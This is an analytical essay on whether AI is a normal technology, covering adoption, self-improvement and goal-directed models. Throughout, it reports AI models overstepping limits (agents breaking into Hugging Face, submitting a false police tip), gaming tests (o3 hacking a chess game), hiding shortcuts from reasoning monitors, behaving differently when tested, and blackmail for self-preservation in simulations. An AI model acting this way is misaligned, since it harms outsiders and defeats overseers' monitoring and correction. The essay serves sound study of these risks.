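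Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a further report published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two months it took to detect and report this "unacceptable", although the tip had been marked as spam.

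These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reasons both to play down accidents and to advertise how capable their models are.

### Whose decision was it?

Some experts thought the press had misdescribed the Hugging Face hack. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had cheated to do what its developers asked, and so had not "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, blaming OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and saying that talk of autonomous models lets the company escape responsibility.

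Much in OpenAI's report supports Khlaaf. Agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways since May and had caused an outage in early July, before the break-in. The report also says the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

Bad engineering and autonomy can both contribute to an AI incident. A gap in security is a much bigger problem if the AI system can look for ways out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to both a failure of operational security and models that were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

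Narayanan and Kapoor's framework leads to much the same reading as Khlaaf's. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. On this view, people at OpenAI chose to run very capable agents with safeguards off, and they can choose differently next time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute what agents can do. In May 2026, they and three colleagues wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

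People choose how much autonomy to give an AI, but their choice doesn't always limit what it does, and the harm can fall on others. OpenAI chose to run an isolated test and never decided to give the agents access to the internet, but the isolation failed. The damage was at Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's choice.

The second difficulty also makes slow diffusion less reassuring. In another post that May, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about criminals, but the same applies to an agent that attacks by accident. Their answer to such harms is *resilience*, which means strengthening defences throughout society instead of restricting what AI companies may release. If Hugging Face's defences had been strong enough, the agents would have failed, whatever OpenAI had done wrong.

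Someone can accept that autonomy changes the risk from AI and still expect familiar law to deal with it. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s and teaches at Stanford, holds both views. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the idea that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", and says that AI has risks "like any powerful technology". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but agents alarm him, and he puts them in a different category. The dangers he wants people to address include cybersecurity and product liability.

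The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's paper makes a bleaker comparison with the past. It refers to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 term for disasters such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where small faults combined in a way that no operator had foreseen. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in complicated systems whose parts are closely linked. If that is the right precedent for autonomous agents, their similarity to past technologies is a reason to expect more accidents.

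### Will people keep choosing to supervise?

An organisation that requires a person to approve every step must pay for that person's time and wait for each approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that this use is growing rapidly. People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This involves much less oversight than checking each action, which someone running several agents at once could not do. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

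Competition can push a firm to give up supervision even when the result is bad overall. Suppose that approving an agent's actions costs a firm $40,000 a year, and that going without approval adds a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that costs the firm $2 million and strangers $3 million. If the firm drops approval, it saves $40,000 a year but loses an average of $20,000 to the added accidents. It comes out $20,000 ahead and can undercut a more careful rival. But if we include the harm to strangers, those accidents cost an average of $50,000 a year, more than the $40,000 saved.

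Companies don't always give in to the pressure. Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere, although only California had ordered it to stop, and Anthropic gave up live internet access in its evaluations, even though this makes the evaluations less realistic. Both companies acted after incidents that did little damage. A firm has less reason to be careful about an accident that hasn't happened yet and would mostly hurt other people.

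Liability law exists partly to correct this. If a court made the firm pay for the whole accident, dropping human approval would cost it $50,000 a year instead of $20,000, so the firm would keep the approval step. This works only if victims find out who harmed them. Hugging Face found out within days, once OpenAI came forward. Anthropic took more than six months to find the January break-in in its own records.

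## Does AI move too fast for the remedies that worked before?

It is fairly ordinary for a company to take six months to discover a break-in, but AI models improved a great deal while Anthropic failed to notice this one. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples in six months.

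People who say that AI moves too fast for familiar remedies may mean that it acts quickly, improves quickly or spreads quickly. Speed of any kind makes a remedy fail only if the harm grows or changes too much during the response lag, the time people or institutions take to correct it. Flu viruses change constantly, but vaccines roughly keep up because the World Health Organization updates its recommendations on which strains to target twice a year. Asbestos killed people slowly, often decades after they had breathed it in, but the response was slower still. A London doctor told a government committee about a death from it in 1906, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

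Fast action is the easiest kind of speed to deal with, because a machine can respond to it. An overloaded wire overheats in seconds, but a fuse melts first and cuts the current. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's software paused trading long before any official understood what was happening. A spending limit on an AI agent likewise works however fast the agent spends. But somebody has to set the limit beforehand and guess correctly what it should cover.

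Fast improvement is harder to handle because a safeguard that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's. METR, which measures AI, has a similar problem. According to Newsroom America, it has had to add tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set.

The speed at which use spreads determines how many people a harm reaches before anyone corrects it.

### How much changes while people respond?

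If a quantity doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the response takes effect. A legislature may need two years to pass a law. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the quantity doubles 6.7 times in those two years, growing about 100-fold. Time horizons used to double more slowly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put their historical doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, which gives about 11-fold growth in two years.

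| Response lag | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 2 years | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |

A 100-fold increase would take the best public models from 27 hours to 2,700, well over a year of full-time work for one person. An 11-fold increase would take them to about 300 hours, or seven to eight working weeks.

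The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway between those dates. Legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission had barely considered.

Task length doesn't measure harm, though. A person can write a phishing email in minutes, so models could do it when their time horizons were short, and longer horizons make little difference to phishing. A break-in that takes an expert a week may be beyond every model until one can suddenly do it. Defenders also get better models. The calculation shows only how out of date a rule about AI's abilities may be by the time it takes effect. It also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which it hasn't. Greenblatt put it at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

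The formula can also be used to set a deadline. If a safeguard will keep working until time horizons are ten times as long, people have 3.3 doublings to put it in place, which is 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. Regulators have sometimes moved much faster than that. The SEC approved pauses in trading of individual shares about five weeks after the Flash Crash, largely because it could extend a tool that exchanges already had. But Australia's ban on social media for children took effect 19 years after Facebook opened to the public.

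### How quickly are people adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will arrive much more slowly than its abilities improve. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe four stages between a new method and its wider effects: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Diffusion may require new laws, norms and kinds of organisation.

Narayanan's World Bank slides give each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods. "Uplift studies", which test how much a product helps its users, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure what comes after. METR's time horizons belong to the first stage, so even a 100-fold increase in them would not imply a similar increase in use.

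Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of slow uptake comes from decisions with serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods like those behind chatbots.

Complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal, which is one reason for caution. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to identify patients whose doctors already knew they had it.

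Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt popular claims that AI is spreading faster than any technology before it. A well-known chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Facebook, Spotify or Netflix. They reply that Facebook was of little use to people until their friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT's early numbers also included many people who were just curious. A year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

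These are good objections to the chart, but they don't show that adoption is slow, because 200 million users after little more than a year is still a lot.

### Do the most eager users set the pace?

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Even the boldest hospital is cautious compared with Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, xAI updated Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote vile posts for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

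That episode supports Alexander's point about recklessness, but it gives less reason to worry about the response lag. The faulty update reached everyone at once, but because xAI controlled every copy, it could withdraw the update within hours.

The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation, and their staff are good at using AI. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and American Defense Department contracts with four AI companies worth $800 million in total. He suggests that a chatbot may have helped design the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025, since several models recommended a similar formula when people asked. The government denied this, and the similarity is weak evidence at best.

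Alexander's general point is right for harms that one eager user can cause, since one careless army can do damage even if most hospitals are careful. But an economy's productivity depends on millions of ordinary firms, including those that are slow to adopt AI. Both sides can therefore be right about diffusion while talking about different effects.

Recent figures for AI adoption depend heavily on what counts as use. Shimabukuro (2026) reports from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI. Generative AI had reached 53 percent of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in these surveys, someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

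Hours of use are a better measure of intensity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which works out to about 25 percent for each hour of use. Ten times as much use would make a large difference even if AI had become no more useful per hour since then.

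Alexander objects that hours of use are a poor guide to importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He prefers to look at what users will pay. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it grew at an annual rate of eightfold, doubling every four months. Half of all adults already use AI, so the number of users cannot keep growing that fast, and most of the growth has to come from customers who spend more. This is strong evidence that some customers are using AI more heavily, but a fairly small number of software companies could account for much of the spending, so it is weak evidence that ordinary firms have reorganised.

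Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies, spoke about AI at a conference of historians in November 2026. In his introduction to the published talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), he calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". The talk describes how a few enthusiasts usually show what a tool can do, others try it, and most people wait until it is obviously useful and easy to use. Vinsel says he is a slow adopter himself, but he considers it settled that AI tools are useful for historical research.

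### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In the AI Futures Project's view, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would matter much less if AI laboratories could use AI to build far better AI. Alexander calls this the key disagreement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The idea is now called "recursive self-improvement", and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is.

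People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases in which people still do almost all the work and the gains soon fade. In that sense, it has already begun. The fully closed loop that worries Narayanan is a much narrower idea, and he quotes OpenAI as saying that it "is not happening today".

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more broadly that the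 company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The doubling is uncertain even for well-specified tasks. METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

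METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic's rate would have reached only about 1.2 without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

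Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. But it was also about to sell shares to the public, as Salvaggio notes, so it had an obvious interest in appearing to progress quickly. However, METR took no payment, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

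Earlier estimates were more cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model and its tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range is still possible.

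AI is weaker at the parts of research that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method works in those fields because software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

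This weakness is compatible with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. A laboratory can move faster because AI writes code and runs experiments, even if people still have most of the best ideas. In a note from September, Narayanan warns against assuming that automating tasks speeds up progress, and cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release updates moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. Narayanan also thinks that researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. METR's assessment is some evidence against the software precedent, because METR measured how good the resulting models were, not how much code people produced.

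### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace implies a much larger change for researchers. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods, she notes. If each used to add one unit of progress a year, and compute still does, then methods have to improve three times as fast, adding three units a year, to raise the total from two to four.

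Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the pace takes nine times the work. Cotra estimates four to nine times the work, then raises the figure to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

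Cotra's calculation assumes the doubling, so it adds no evidence for it. The staff's reports are a separate source, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but the programmers believed they had been 20 percent faster.

Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. That depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to speed up without more computing power.

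A small difference in the strength of the loop greatly changes how fast AI improves. Imagine two cases in which AI doubles the efficiency of its methods in the first 12 months. If each further doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before, five doublings take under three years, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into 40 months. If each takes 30 percent longer because ideas get harder to find, five doublings take nine years.

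Davidson thinks the recent speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large gain from extra research work. A shortage could still block such gains later. The research group Epoch AI argues in *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a laboratory with a huge number of AI researchers also needs ways to coordinate them on one project. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

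Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there would be no such moment, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerous. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

### What would faster research leave unchanged?

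In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the first claim and still right about the third, because the obstacles they point to are mostly outside the laboratory.

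Suppose a drug needs two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 8.2. Even instant research would leave eight years. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists similar delays across the economy, including court cases, regulatory compliance and the work of connecting new systems to old ones.

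Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI will increasingly have to learn from the world and not just from existing text. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more driving and the data from that driving improved the software, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Much of what firms know is unwritten, and they may not want to share the rest. Societies also limit experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is right.

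Alexander answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the decades reflect how inefficiently AI learned from its experience. He sees no reason future systems couldn't learn from far less. That is a fair reply about driving, though a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how the physical world behaves. The reply doesn't apply to drug trials, where doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to get around some of the remaining obstacles by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

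External bottlenecks slow down benefits more reliably than harms. A new drug has to pass through trials, hospitals and insurers before it helps anyone, while a thief can use a stolen password immediately. AI can also do harm before anyone releases it as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it, but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was for OpenAI's internal use only. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure and monitor them will matter much more.

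The public also learns late what laboratories can do. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is about as long as time horizons take to double.

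## Does it matter that AI systems pursue goals?

A safety review that comes out four months late is still useful if its subject stays the same. American engineers inspect most road bridges once every two years, which is usually often enough because rust and cracks grow slowly. They can also trust what they find, because a bridge holds up no better during an inspection than at any other time.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators' equipment measured emissions accurately during the tests, but the results didn't show how much the cars polluted in ordinary driving. Volkswagen designed the software to do this. The worry about AI systems that pursue goals is that they might also behave differently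 when tested, even if nobody designed them to.

Some hazards change when people try to stop them, while others, such as earthquakes, do not. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948, because the drug killed the other strains and left the resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria adapt without an aim and over many generations, whereas a goal-directed system can adapt within a single attempt, because it selects actions for their predicted effect and tries something else when one fails.

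### Why do old failure rates stop applying?

Suppose two night guards at a warehouse each fall asleep on 10 percent of nights, independently of each other. Both are asleep on 1 percent of nights, so if a fire starts on a random night, there is a 1 percent chance that nobody is awake. Engineers multiply failure rates in the same way when they add a backup pump or a second engine. The method works because nothing is looking for the moment when both will fail. But a burglar who can see the guards can wait for a night when both are asleep, which takes 100 nights on average.

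Safe test results are also weaker evidence if a system can recognise when it is being tested. The earlier calculation, which used invented figures, assumed that a dangerous system would cause a disaster in 20 percent of trials. Ten safe trials then reduced the probability that AI is dangerously different to about 1.2 percent, from a starting value of 10 percent. If a dangerous system recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, it would cause a disaster in only 2 percent of trials, and ten safe trials would reduce the probability only to about 8 percent.

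Testers already face this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If 9 of 43 brake pads had failed a test, an engineer could put the true failure rate between 11 and 35 percent and expect much the same on the road, because a brake pad can't recognise a test. Claude's rate in ordinary use may be far lower than in the test, because Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models realising they were being tested.

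### How does a good measure go bad?

Developers would have less to fear from a goal-directed system if they could specify exactly the right goal. But they often reward a stand-in for it, such as whether a program passes automated tests. A measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target (*Goodhart's law*), as social media companies found when they ranked posts by engagement.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at an easy programming task. It writes a correct program in 1,000 of them, and in 10 it finds a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem. About 99 percent of the programs that pass are correct, so passing is strong evidence that a program is correct. Now suppose the task is so hard that the model writes a correct program only once in 10,000 attempts, while it still finds the shortcut 10 times. The tests are just as strict, but only 1 of the 11 programs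 that pass is correct. If the developer rewards every pass, training will make the shortcut more common.

In an extreme test, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won normally, while the older o1-preview attempted to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs. Both models are old by now, and since they had no honest way to win, these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat at ordinary work.

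The obvious remedy is to penalise cheating. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses when this works. In a simple version, breaking a rule earns an extra reward g, a monitor catches the violation with probability d, and the penalty is P. Breaking the rule increases the average reward if g is greater than d × P. If g is 10 and P is 30, a monitor that catches half of all violations imposes an average penalty of 15 per violation, so training discourages them. If it catches only a quarter, the average penalty is 7.5 and training encourages them.

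Baum worries that more training can lower the share of violations that the monitor catches, because the model is still rewarded for those the monitor misses. A developer could raise the penalty, but then every false alarm would punish honest work more heavily. Baum also argues that separate training in good behaviour may not be enough, since a model that can tell it apart from training on tasks may learn to respect the rules only during the good-behaviour training. This analysis of incentives explains why such behaviour could arise but does not estimate how often it does.

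### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning?

Google has measured a related effect. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice a model planning to cheat. In Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

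Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions. Over the same period, the share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

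Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them in its written reasoning at the start and about 80 at the end. Somebody who counted only those mentions would have concluded that cheating had fallen by 10 percent, when it had risen by 26 percent.

In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, Google was analysing an existing small run that produced none of its released models, so the exact percentages may not apply to a larger model.

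The result also doesn't show that the model wanted to hide its shortcuts. Training favoured reasoning that left them out, much as penicillin favoured the strains it could not kill. Whether or not the model meant to hide them, its reasoning became less useful for detecting cheating. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Why might different goals lead to the same behaviour?

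*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals would take many of the same intermediate steps, because those steps are useful for almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that it would resist attempts to switch it off, since it could not play while off, and that it would also try to keep its goal from changing and to acquire resources such as computing power.

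Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He added that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a very clever machine to notice that its goal is a foolish one. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom assumes that a machine would have a survival instinct like an animal's. But their argument does need several other assumptions:

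- The system has a fairly stable goal that concerns the world beyond its current task.
- It understands that people could frustrate this goal by switching it off or retraining it.
- It can do something to prevent this, and the attempt is worth the cost and the risk.
- Its goal does not already include accepting correction from people.

The longer an AI system's task, the more it can improve its chance of finishing by stopping people from switching it off. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone switches the system off, and that it could prevent this by an act with a 5 percent chance of getting it shut down immediately. If it interferes, it has a 95 percent chance of finishing, however long the task is. If it doesn't, it has a 99 percent chance of finishing a one-day task but only a 37 percent chance of finishing a 100-day task. A system that reasons only about finishing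 its work would therefore interfere in the long task but not the short one, and companies want to give AI longer tasks.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's version of the argument. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. But he found no general tendency to take the other steps on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

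Developers don't choose goals at random either. They train models on human writing and then on examples of helpful behaviour, which may make a model more willing to accept correction than Omohundro's robot. But human writing also contains many characters who fight to stay alive, and a model may learn to do the same.

### Do current models have goals of their own?

A satnav finds a new route whenever the driver misses a turn, but it has no preference about where the driver goes tomorrow. An AI agent can likewise be persistent during a task without any aim that lasts beyond it. To show that a model had a stable long-term aim, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same outcome across unrelated tasks and under different instructions, even when doing so reduced its reward.

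The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, which is a short-term aim. Anthropic at first gave an even milder explanation of its own models' break-ins. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in writing that they were best understood as a result of misconfiguration rather than "evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this. Anthropic has since put part of the blame on the models. Doing harm to complete a narrow task is a failure of alignment, but it is very different from pursuing a secret plan.

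Simulations offer the most striking evidence that AI systems pursue goals. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

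This looks very much like the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and a model trained on many thrillers may just have continued the story. In a variation, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This is a good reason to distrust tests that a model can recognise, though it doesn't settle why the model resorted to blackmail.

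Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more failures on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. In simulations, models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. These look more like bad responses to separate situations than steps towards one goal, since helping a fraudster and coaching a whistleblower hardly serve the same aim.

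There is also evidence that models are improving. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report which finds that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

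Better test scores would settle whether a bridge had become safer, but they don't show whether training has removed an AI model's bad behaviour or only taught the model to recognise tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, and says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

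### Why did METR think the risk was low?

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers from its own models. Its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

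METR staff reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

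Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors, because limited ability is the protection most likely to disappear as models improve. Good monitoring or a lack of harmful goals might last longer.

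### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Human criminals and hostile states also pursue goals and change course when someone blocks them, so someone who thinks AI is just another technology can reply that security specialists already know how to deal with such opponents. For example, British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, and thieves switched to online and telephone purchases. Losses from those purchases rose from about £150 million in 2004 to nearly £330 million in 2008, and total card fraud rose from about £505 million to £610 million. The banks then improved their checks on remote purchases, and by 2010 the total had fallen to about £365 million. Familiar methods kept the losses tolerable, even though the thieves had found a way around the first remedy.

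Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people can control AI without aligning it. They say this does not seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In passages the AI Futures Project quotes from their original essay, they place most of their hope in methods between locking a superintelligence away and having a person approve everything it does. These methods include audits and monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly.

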